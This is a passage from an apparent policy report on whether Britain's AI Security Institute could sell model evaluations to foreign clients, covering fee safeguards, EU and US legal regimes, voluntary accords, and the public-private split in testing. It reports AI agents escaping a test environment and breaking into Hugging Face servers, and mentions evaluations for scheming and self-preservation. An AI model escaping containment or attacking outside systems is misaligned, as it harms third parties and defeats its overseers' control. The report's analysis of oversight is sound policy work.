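In July, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

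OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no details of the violations.

The researchers disputed this. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

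The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can legitimately stop employees from sharing some information with an evaluator, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, an evaluator may hear less from the remaining employees, even if the firings were justified.

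An evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing with the developer, before work starts, on which employees may talk to it, what they may share and how they can raise a concern without going through their managers. The developer would also promise not to punish anyone who kept to those terms. Both sides could then cite the agreement in a dispute.

### What safeguards would cost a fee-charging institute

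An institute that charged fees would need protection from its clients, developers and its own ministers. The earlier worked example shows the costs most clearly. In it, AISI charged £300,000 a job, had fixed costs of £2 million a year and broke even at 23 jobs.

Clients should pay in full before testing starts, and the fee should never depend on the result. AISI would lose almost nothing from these rules except a few customers who wanted more leverage. Capping the share of income from any one client would cost more. If the cap were 15% of fee income and one client wanted five of the 23 jobs, AISI would have to turn down two of the five. Unless it found replacements, its small surplus would become a loss of £135,200.

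Independent checking would be the most expensive safeguard. If another laboratory repeated one job in five at the same cost, each job would cost an average of £42,240 more. To break even, AISI would then need 43 customers instead of 23, or a fee about 14% higher. It could save money by having only the automated tests repeated. The original contract would have to include the client's permission, because the second laboratory would need the same data and access.

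AISI should set a minimum scope for each type of test. Clients could pay for more testing but couldn't remove the parts most likely to embarrass them. Some would go to a cheaper private firm that let them choose the scope. AISI would have to accept losing that business to avoid putting its name on tests designed to find no problems.

Publication is the most awkward safeguard because a foreign ministry would be paying largely for confidentiality. AISI could keep sensitive findings secret but list every paid job in a public register, with the client, the type of test, the system tested and whether AISI finished the work. Clients could then no longer hide the existence of an unwelcome report. Security services would probably refuse to appear in the register, so AISI would have to turn them away or serve them under a separate arrangement, without offering the results to anyone else as independent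 evidence.

Staff should not hold shares in companies they test, and should wait perhaps a year before joining one. Either rule would make recruitment even harder. AISI might have to compensate people for the wait, and some of the best candidates would still turn down the job.

AISI would also need to survive the loss of a large client or a developer's cooperation. A reserve equal to three months of the service's fixed costs would be £500,000. With 23 jobs and a surplus of £42,400 a year, AISI would take almost 12 years to save this, so the Treasury would have to provide the money at the start. The public grant for AISI's other work should not depend on fee income, because losing a client could then reduce the funding for Britain's own testing.

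As a last safeguard, ministers should have no power to change a report, delay it or see it before the client does, though they could decide which countries AISI may work for. A ministry in Ghana would have little reason to pay for a British report that the Foreign Office could edit. This is the hardest safeguard for ministers to accept, because influence abroad is their main reason to sell tests.

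## Whether existing rules would accept a foreign government's report

VCA has customers because the law requires carmakers to buy its approvals. AISI could sell its assessments much more easily if a law required AI developers to buy outside assessments and accepted AISI's. Several laws and pledges now call for outside assessments. Suppose an American developer buys an AISI report on its newest model, hoping to meet one of them.

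The report would most likely count under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and under two voluntary pledges from autumn 2026. It would not count under the EU's rules for high-risk systems. In the United States, the one state law that makes developers hire an outside assessor requires an audit of the company, whereas AISI tests models.

### Enacted law: high-risk systems in the EU

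The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on companies that sell AI for certain high-risk uses. Most of them assess their own systems. A company selling software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, for example, needs no outside assessor, so it has no need to buy an assessment from AISI for this purpose. The Act requires an outside assessor for biometric systems, such as face recognition, unless the company has fully applied the EU's official standards. It also requires one for AI in products such as medical devices, where product law already requires an outside check.

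That assessor must be a "notified body", an organisation that an EU country has approved for the task and reported to the European Commission. Article 31 requires a notified body to be "established under the national law of a Member State" and to have legal personality. AISI meets neither requirement because it is a directorate of a British ministry.

Being a state body does not by itself disqualify an evaluator. Article 31 excuses a notified body from buying liability insurance if its government accepts the liability or is directly responsible for the assessment, so the drafters evidently expected some notified bodies to be public. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public regulator acts as the notified body. LNE, the French public laboratory, has legal personality and could apply. Its subsidiary GMED is already a notified body for medical devices.

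Article 39 makes an exception for assessors from a country that has a suitable agreement with the EU, provided they meet equivalent requirements. Britain's 2020 trade agreement with the EU includes no general mutual recognition of this kind, and accreditation by UKAS would not substitute for it. VCA avoided the same problem by setting up its company in Italy. If AISI did the same, the new company would have to avoid advising developers on their safeguards, because Article 31 bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence.

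A developer could still put AISI's report in the technical file it gives to a notified body. The notified body would treat the report as evidence and make its own decision, and it would have to run its own tests if it was not satisfied with the developer's. AISI might also work as a notified body's subcontractor, but subcontractors must meet the requirements of Article 31 too. Read literally, those requirements again rule out a British directorate.

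The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the duties that would bring them customers start later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Enacted law and a voluntary code: general-purpose models in the EU

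The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable ones to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, but the companies may do this themselves. The commitment to bring in outside evaluators comes from a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can rely on it to show that it complies with Article 55, while a company that hasn't signed has to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine these companies began a year later.

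Whether the code would accept a foreign government's report depends on Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter. Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and must promise to protect confidential information. The criteria do not mention nationality or exclude governments.

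AISI would easily meet the requirement for expertise. To judge its security, a developer would want to see what AISI has changed since its agents attacked outsiders in July. A developer satisfied with those changes could probably use AISI's report to meet this commitment, so the code gives AISI its best chance of having a report accepted in any of these regimes.

The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also excuses a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. Qualified evaluators are so few that some developers may be able to use the second excuse honestly, but that would be harder if AISI offered paid tests.

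However, most of the leading signatories already get tests from AISI for free. They would pay only for something the free arrangement lacks, such as a guaranteed date or coverage of a model that AISI would not have chosen. Paying would weaken AISI's claim to independence, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could reasonably ask about that. The Office could also find the developer's evidence inadequate even with a good report from AISI.

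### Enacted law: Illinois, California and Virginia

Three US states passed laws on outside audits of AI in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois bill and testified on the California bills. Of the three, only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor.

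Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year. It sets rules for the auditor's access and for retaining and publishing the results. It also requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, covering cybersecurity and internal governance as well as their models.

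An auditor therefore has to find out whether the company does what its framework promises. AISI's report on how well a model can hack would be useful evidence for one part of that audit. For the whole audit, AISI would have to interview managers, check records and examine the company's security. Schellman's auditors do this kind of work every week, and AISI's testers mostly don't. A developer might sensibly hire a firm like Schellman for the audit and give it AISI's test results.

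Whether AISI could sign the audit itself depends on how the statute defines an independent auditor. The Transparency Coalition does not give that definition or the date of the first audits, and a seller would need both before spending money on the Illinois market.

California passed two laws that work together. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene interested parties to write standards for independent verification organisations, the American term for outside auditors of AI safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars any unregistered person or company from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, but the register could still affect AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so an AISI tester who visited them to carry out an audit for Illinois might have to register in California first.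 AISI could try to avoid registering by calling its work an evaluation, but Illinois might then refuse to count it as an audit.

An earlier Californian law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires less. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer can already mention AISI's tests in these disclosures. It could also state that no outside evaluator was involved, because the law doesn't require outside testing.

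Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing independent auditors. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Until they pass one, Virginia imposes no duty that AISI's report could satisfy.

### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would create a captive market like VCA's. It is not law. The text of 2 June 2026 is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and the bill number is blank, so they had not formally introduced it. One part of the draft calls for audits every six months, but another appears to assume they are yearly.

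Section 112 applies to developers that have trained a frontier model and whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Within a year of the Act becoming law, and twice a year after that, they would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to check that they obey the Act and judge whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate. A developer that didn't hire one could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or about $30 million after a month, which is far more than even an expensive audit would cost.

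CAISI's director would issue the licences. The draft requires "each person or entity" wanting to do this work to get one, and it has no rule on nationality or state bodies. American courts often presume that "person" in a statute excludes governments. But in *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a foreign government was a person under antitrust law, and "entity" is broader still. The British government could therefore probably apply on AISI's behalf. A British company could also apply, with less legal doubt.

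AISI would have more trouble with the conditions attached to a licence:

- **Independence.** An applicant has to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The draft does not ask for independence from governments, so AISI's public funding would help it. Fees from developers would need more explaining.
- **An opinion on risk.** The verifier's lead auditor signs an opinion on whether the developer's planned responses would reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. AISI has declined to call any model safe, and here it would have to weigh the benefits as well.
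- **Openness to CAISI.** CAISI could demand the full report and the materials behind it. AISI keeps many of its methods secret.
- **Enforcement.** If a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have seven days to refer the matter to the US attorney general. British officials would have to report an American company to American prosecutors.
- **Loss of the licence.** CAISI would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out to fall short.

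In return, a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits if a catastrophe happened, except those over deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury. AISI would not get this protection if it sold the same developer a report without a licence.

A report from an unlicensed evaluator would still have some use under section 111. Large developers would have to publish how they use third parties to assess their risks, much as they do in California, and the section does not require those third parties to be licensed. A developer could include AISI's report in those disclosures but would still need a licensed verifier.

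The audit requirement would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Since developers would have up to a year to hire their first verifier, AISI might be building a service for a market that lasts only two years. Section 121 would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed. Courts would have to decide how much of Illinois's audit requirement remained in force.

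The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has gone slightly further through Congress. Four senators introduced the bill on 26 February, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It would give CAISI a statutory basis and task it with helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. These practices would not require anyone to buy a report, but they might influence what American buyers expect of a good one.

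### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
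2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) interprets its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

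A developer could probably name AISI as its outside assessor. "Evaluator" describes AISI's work well, and the commitment does not appear to be limited to private or American bodies. But AISI could cover only some of the controls, so the developer would probably need an auditor as well. AISI can test whether a model's safeguards stop a determined attacker, while checking whether staff respond to alerts overnight is an auditor's job.

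The US government's attitude matters more than the wording of the rules. After the White House's September request to hold new models back from AISI, a developer would be wise to ask US officials before relying on a British report. The separate June executive order leaves no room for a foreign report, because the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement.

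Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, welcomes the commitment but criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to make an independent assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments, but her criticism is sound, because a developer could hire an inexperienced consultant for a week and truthfully say that it had used an outside evaluator.

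Closing this gap would have drawbacks for AISI. AISI qualifies because the definition is missing, and a definition based on accreditation could exclude it until UKAS had accredited it. Desai also thinks buyers should be wary of an assessor that helped to design the controls it is assessing. A strict version of that rule would bar AISI from assessing models whose safeguards it had helped to fix. She adds that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, a caution that applies to both AISI and her own auditors.

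### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Developers commit to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators" where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. In a broader passage, the signatories commit to meet safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The text does not define these terms.

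This wording does not exclude state or foreign institutes, and the signatories plainly had public testers in mind. They recognise that NAAIMES, the international network to which AISI belongs, can help make evaluation results easier to compare and more accessible to other countries. A developer that bought a report from AISI could say it had kept its promise.

It could also keep its promise without buying anything, because its support for outside testing need only be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and AISI's free tests are an existing practice. The American framework is another, and a developer could cite it as a reason to make AISI wait. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it also has no shared limits on risk, and reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that it lacks enforcement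 power.

The list of signatories has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and is still open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. AISI therefore could not use the Paris Call to persuade Google to buy a report.

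Britain's signature could even leave AISI with less to sell. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If AISI does this, any government or company could read those findings for free, and AISI could sell only the sensitive ones.

### The regimes compared

| Regime and status | Who may assess | Does a state body qualify? | Does a foreign body qualify? | What remains unclear |
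|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems. Enacted; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | A notified body, where the Act requires an outside assessor | Yes, if an EU country approves it and it has legal personality | Only under an agreement between its country and the EU | Whether a British tester could work as a subcontractor |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models. Voluntary, but tied to duties in force since August 2025 | A qualified, independent external evaluator | Probably | Probably | Whether an evaluator that the developer pays is independent enough for the AI Office |
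| Illinois SB 315. Enacted in 2026 | An independent third-party auditor | Depends on the statute's definition of an auditor | Depends on the same definition | How much of the yearly audit a model test could cover |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405. Enacted in 2026; no duty to buy an audit | An auditor on the state register | Depends on the terms of registration | Depends on the same terms | What standards the working groups will set, and whether a model test counts as an audit |
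| Virginia HB 797. Enacted in 2026; a study only | Nobody yet | Not decided | Not decided | Whether legislators will pass a licensing law |
| Great American AI Act. Discussion draft of June 2026 | A verifier licensed by CAISI | Probably | Probably | Whether Congress will pass it, and whether CAISI would license another government |
| White House accord. Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Probably | Probably | What "independent" means, and whether Washington would object to a foreign tester |
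| Paris Call. Voluntary; signed on 9 November 2026 | A qualified independent evaluator | Yes, on its wording | Yes, on its wording | When outside testing is "appropriate", and who decides |

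## How public and private testers complement, compete with and depend on each other

Most of the laws and pledges on outside assessment allow for both public institutes and private firms, so governments have to decide how much of the work to do themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for an answer in nine older auditing regimes, eight American and one European.

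### Nine industries and a rule for AI

Stein and colleagues scored each of nine industries from 1 to 3 on factors such as how uncertain its risks are, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how hard its claims are to verify and how sensitive the evidence is. For most of the industries, they also estimated how many public employees do the auditing. They scaled those numbers to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for American generative AI in 2024.

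| What the auditors check | Average score | Public staff | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | – | – |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | – | – |
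| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies tend to do more of the work in industries with high scores. In aviation, officials help to write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step rule:

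1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or the evidence is sensitive and costly to check, use a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
2. For less critical audits, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. A large volume of audits with little sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Give each task to the type of auditor that fits.

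One proposal for AI would have public bodies take part directly in tests for severe risks when those tests need more access than an ordinary user has. Under public oversight, private firms would audit companies' management and most of their security, and run standard benchmarks through the public interface.

The study shows who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues instead assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit its risks. Some of their measures are crude. For example, they judged public concern by counting Google News results, and found 43 million for cybersecurity at nuclear plants but under 12 million for planes. Their score for AI runs from 1.7 to 2.9, which covers most of the table, so a government still has to judge for itself how dangerous AI is.

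The study concludes that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI turns out to be as critical as aviation or nuclear power. The nuclear figure is the least reliable because it is scaled up from about 36 people. Scaling by revenue is also a poor guide, as the study acknowledges. If AI revenue quadrupled, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 auditors instead of about 720, even if developers released no more frontier models than before.

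A second estimate, for testing a single model, is more useful. If AI proves highly critical, Stein and colleagues expect four jobs to each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month: probing by experts, tests with added tools or access to the model's internals, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. That makes 40 to 400 person-months per model, whereas a standard benchmark needs one to three people for a week. AISI's 100 or so technical staff could do all four jobs for three to 30 models a year if they did nothing else.

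### Where testing has departed from the rule

Private organisations are starting to audit companies, as the rule recommends. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot audit by AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. According to the same article, the Illinois audit requirement will start on 1 January 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

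Developers are using private evaluators to test for some of the least understood severe risks, although Stein and colleagues' rule says an evaluator chosen by the developer should work only on well-understood risks that can be tested in a standard way. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research as having received early versions of an Anthropic model. AISI tested its version for misalignment, including self-preservation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (an AI covertly pursuing its own goals) among the subjects that outside evaluators test.

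The main reason is access. Stein and colleagues expected public bodies to have an advantage because they could get legal mandates and security clearances. But AISI has no such mandate, and safety testing still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A developer can give a private firm the same early version that it gives AISI, or a better one.

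The rule is more defensible as advice. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid filed false reports even on pollution, which is much easier to measure than scheming. The rule also allows a public body to appoint private auditors, as the proposed American clearinghouse would, so the remedy doesn't have to be a public tester.

Public and private testers can do little with shallow access. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a main way to tell whether a model has noticed a test is to read its written reasoning, which testers can do only if the developer makes it available. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make sure the results are useful.

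The right division of work may also change. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power learned from years of access, wrote clearer guidelines and could then leave more auditing to private firms. Something similar may be starting with human uplift studies. In November, CAISI asked for comments on draft best practices for these studies, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Private testers could follow the final version instead of inventing their own methods.

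### Secret tests beside ordinary ones

Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on a frontier model. Government testers with security clearances can check whether the model could carry out an attack that only intelligence agencies know about. A private firm can check whether the chatbot quotes the right interest rate, reveals other customers' balances or treats some customers worse than others. The firm couldn't run the government's test because it isn't allowed to know about the attack, and the government testers would have to learn a lot about banking to run the firm's.

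The amount of work is another reason for this split, since there are few frontier models but many applications. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it.

Under this arrangement, both testers can miss the same danger. Suppose the bank lets the chatbot make payments. The government tested the model without that ability, and the firm tested the payments using only publicly known attacks. If the secret attack works only on a model that can move money, the bank could be robbed even if both reports were accurate.

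An institute can reduce this risk without revealing its secrets. It could tell the bank never to give this model direct control of payments, without saying why. It could also run the secret attack on the finished chatbot and report only whether the attack succeeded. The second option is better for the bank but takes up the time of scarce public staff, so the institute would have to save it for systems such as payment networks and power grids.

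### What public institutes buy and what they give away

Public institutes already depend on private firms for some of their tests. In February 2025 the American institute agreed to develop evaluations with Scale AI, a company that builds testing tools for governments and businesses. Under the plan Scale announced, it would run the tests for developers, who could choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities that were unlikely to keep up with demand. Scale had a commercial interest in making this argument, but AISI's limited staff makes it plausible.

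FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark, which took 20 months. It contains 600 chemistry questions that someone could ask for a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%, with a plausible range of 63% to 71% from sampling error alone. The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

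Scale wanted to know how much a novice would gain from these models. DualChem alone can't measure that, because a novice with a correct answer might still fail in the laboratory. But it gives CAISI questions that developers haven't seen.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That division of work is sensible, but Scale still has a conflict of interest because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. CAISI should rerun at least a sample of the tests itself before relying on the scores.

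AISI buys outside help even in its core subjects. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract, originally estimated at £2.5 million, with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. The contract covers research and evaluations on what models can do in cyberattacks and on their own. If AISI started selling similar tests abroad, it might have to buy more help from organisations it would be competing with for clients.

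Private testers depend on AISI too, mainly through Inspect, its free evaluation software. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the model through the tasks and records what the model did. A small firm can therefore spend its money on writing good tasks instead of on building software to run them.

Because the software is open source, firms could keep using it if AISI closed. But someone would have to maintain it, for example when developers changed how outside programs connect to their models. If AISI also sold tests, its competitors could reasonably worry that it would design new features around its own paid service. AISI could reassure them by letting outside users share decisions about the software.

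### How private laboratories and governments divide encryption testing

The United States has a long-running programme in which private laboratories do the testing and government makes the final decision. The programme covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data in products such as phones and routers. American federal agencies have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, and other NIST documents describe how it works:

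1. A company hires a private laboratory that NVLAP, the American government accreditor, has accredited.
2. The laboratory tests the module against a published standard and sends its evidence to the programme, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
3. The laboratory pays NIST a fee, and government reviewers check the evidence and send back questions.
4. If the answers satisfy them, the programme issues a certificate that agencies in both countries can use.

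Private laboratories do most of the work, so NIST doesn't have to test every phone and router itself. Government reviewers check each laboratory's report, so buyers don't have to judge it themselves.

But the government's review is slow. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies through the process, shows waits of 728 days in May 2024 for modules tested against the newest standard. In early 2026, the 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The programme's manager, David Hawes, said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and would have fallen further if NIST hadn't lost staff.

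Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in the queue in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 182 modules on 24 November 2026. One was an encryption product from SafeLogic. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, gave its submission date as 19 May and expected approval by the end of the year. Six months after submission, the government still had comments to resolve.

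Government reviewers aren't responsible for every delay. For more than a quarter of the modules that NIST lists by name, the laboratory had to act next. One of Cisco's routers had been waiting for its laboratory since January.

NIST has tried two ways of shortening waits. The first was to issue interim certificates, but they were valid for only two years and involved a less rigorous review, according to atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024). Lawlor says they didn't shorten waits significantly. The second is automation, in which laboratories will submit evidence in a form that software can check for missing items before a person sees it. Celi and colleagues still expect to need human reviewers, for example to notice that a laboratory has submitted a network switch as if it were software.

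The shortage of reviewers has also kept new laboratories out. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) says the government stopped accepting applications for accreditation because it didn't have enough staff to assess applicants in time. The pause applied to all applications since January 2025 and had no end date. As a side effect, it protected existing laboratories from new competitors.

AISI could cause the same kind of bottleneck if it reviewed private firms' tests. Suppose ten firms each sent it 20 reports a year, and each report took a reviewer ten days. Reviewing all 200 would take 2,000 working days, about a year's work for ten people. With only five reviewers, AISI would have 100 unreviewed reports after a year, and a report sent then would wait about a year, by which time the tested model would probably be out of date.

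AISI's reviewers would also have a harder job than NIST's, because they would mostly have no published standard to check against. AISI could keep the work manageable by using software to check every report for basics such as the model version and the number of tasks, and having people examine a random sample in depth. A government that leaves testing to private firms still needs enough reviewers, and the very small oversight teams in Stein and colleagues' table don't prove that a few will do.

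### How a public service could take business from firms or bring it to them

The most obvious danger is that AISI could use public money to undercut private firms. In the earlier worked example, a job cost almost £300,000 including a share of fixed costs, so a firm seeking a 10% return would charge about £328,000. If taxpayers covered AISI's overhead and fixed costs, it could charge £168,000, about half as much. British rules on public charging are meant to prevent this, but they work only if AISI calculates its costs correctly. AISI also tests frontier models for free, and some developers might otherwise pay a firm for similar work.

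A government tester's prestige could matter to buyers as much as price. A minister in another country who has to defend buying a chatbot may find "the British government tested it" more useful than a better report from an unknown company. The AI Security Institute says outside evaluations, whether by governments or other third parties, get their legitimacy from independence and a lack of conflicts of interest, but buyers may give more weight to a government's name.

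Privileged access could also exclude firms, because a developer that wants few outsiders to see an unreleased model might let AISI in and turn a private tester away. Hiring has a similar effect because the field is so small. AISI pays less than private employers, but it can offer interesting work on unreleased models. If it hires a firm's only expert in biological risks, the firm may have to stop selling tests for them. Some of AISI's employees will later join or start private firms, so the loss may not be permanent.

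A public institute can also enlarge the private market. Free software reduces the cost of starting a testing firm, and public contracts give firms income and experience. AISI received 18 bids for the £5 million contract that went to Rethink Priorities UK, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. That contract would pay for about 15 jobs like the one in the worked example, at £328,000 each.

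The evidence for either effect is indirect. The 18 bids show that many organisations wanted the work, though those organisations may have existed without it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. AISI tests their models for free, so this counts against the idea that free public testing destroys demand for private testing, but the developers might have bought more private testing without AISI.

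The paused accreditations are the clearest sign of harm to private firms. A shortage of public reviewers, rather than cheap public tests, caused the pause. NIST's new programme for testing models on unseen data may also compete with firms that sell private benchmarks.

A public institute would probably harm private firms most by selling ordinary application tests, where they have the most to offer. It would harm them less if it stuck to tests that need secret knowledge, which they can't offer. AISI could check for harm by publishing its prices and asking firms each year which contracts and employees they had lost to it.

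### A health ministry buys a medical assistant

Suppose Ghana's health ministry wants an AI assistant for nurses in rural clinics. A local supplier has built it on a closed American model. Nurses will use it in English, Twi, Ewe and Dagbani. The ministry has no testing institute, so it could ask AISI to do all the testing, hire an accredited private firm, or divide the work between them.

| Task | State tests everything | State accredits private firms | State tests severe risks, firms do the rest |
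|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon | AISI | Private firm | AISI |
| Whether its safeguards work in the local languages | AISI, with hired speakers | Private firm | AISI, with the firm's speakers |
| Whether the medical answers are right in all four languages | AISI, with hired clinicians and speakers | Private firm | Private firm |
| How nurses use the assistant in a clinic | AISI | Private firm | Private firm |
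| Whether patient data are secure | AISI | Private firm | Private firm |
| How the supplier handles updates and complaints | AISI | Private firm | Private firm |
| Whether the testers are competent | UKAS | UKAS, with AISI's technical advice | UKAS, with AISI's technical advice |
| Whether to buy the assistant | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry |

The costs below assume 120 staff days for the medical answers, 100 for the clinic trial, 40 for data security and 30 for the supplier's procedures. Severe-risk testing would take 200 days from scratch. If AISI has already tested the model for Britain, it would need 20 days to prepare a summary and try the safeguards in the local languages. The figures for severe risks, data security and procedures come from the lower part of Stein and colleagues' ranges, and the others are guesses.

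Each day costs £1,260 including overhead, as in the earlier worked price. Computing adds £60,000 for the medical tests and another £60,000 for any new severe-risk tests. Private firms add a 10% return. The figures leave out fixed costs and the cost of running the accreditation scheme.

| | State tests everything | State accredits private firms | State tests severe risks, firms do the rest |
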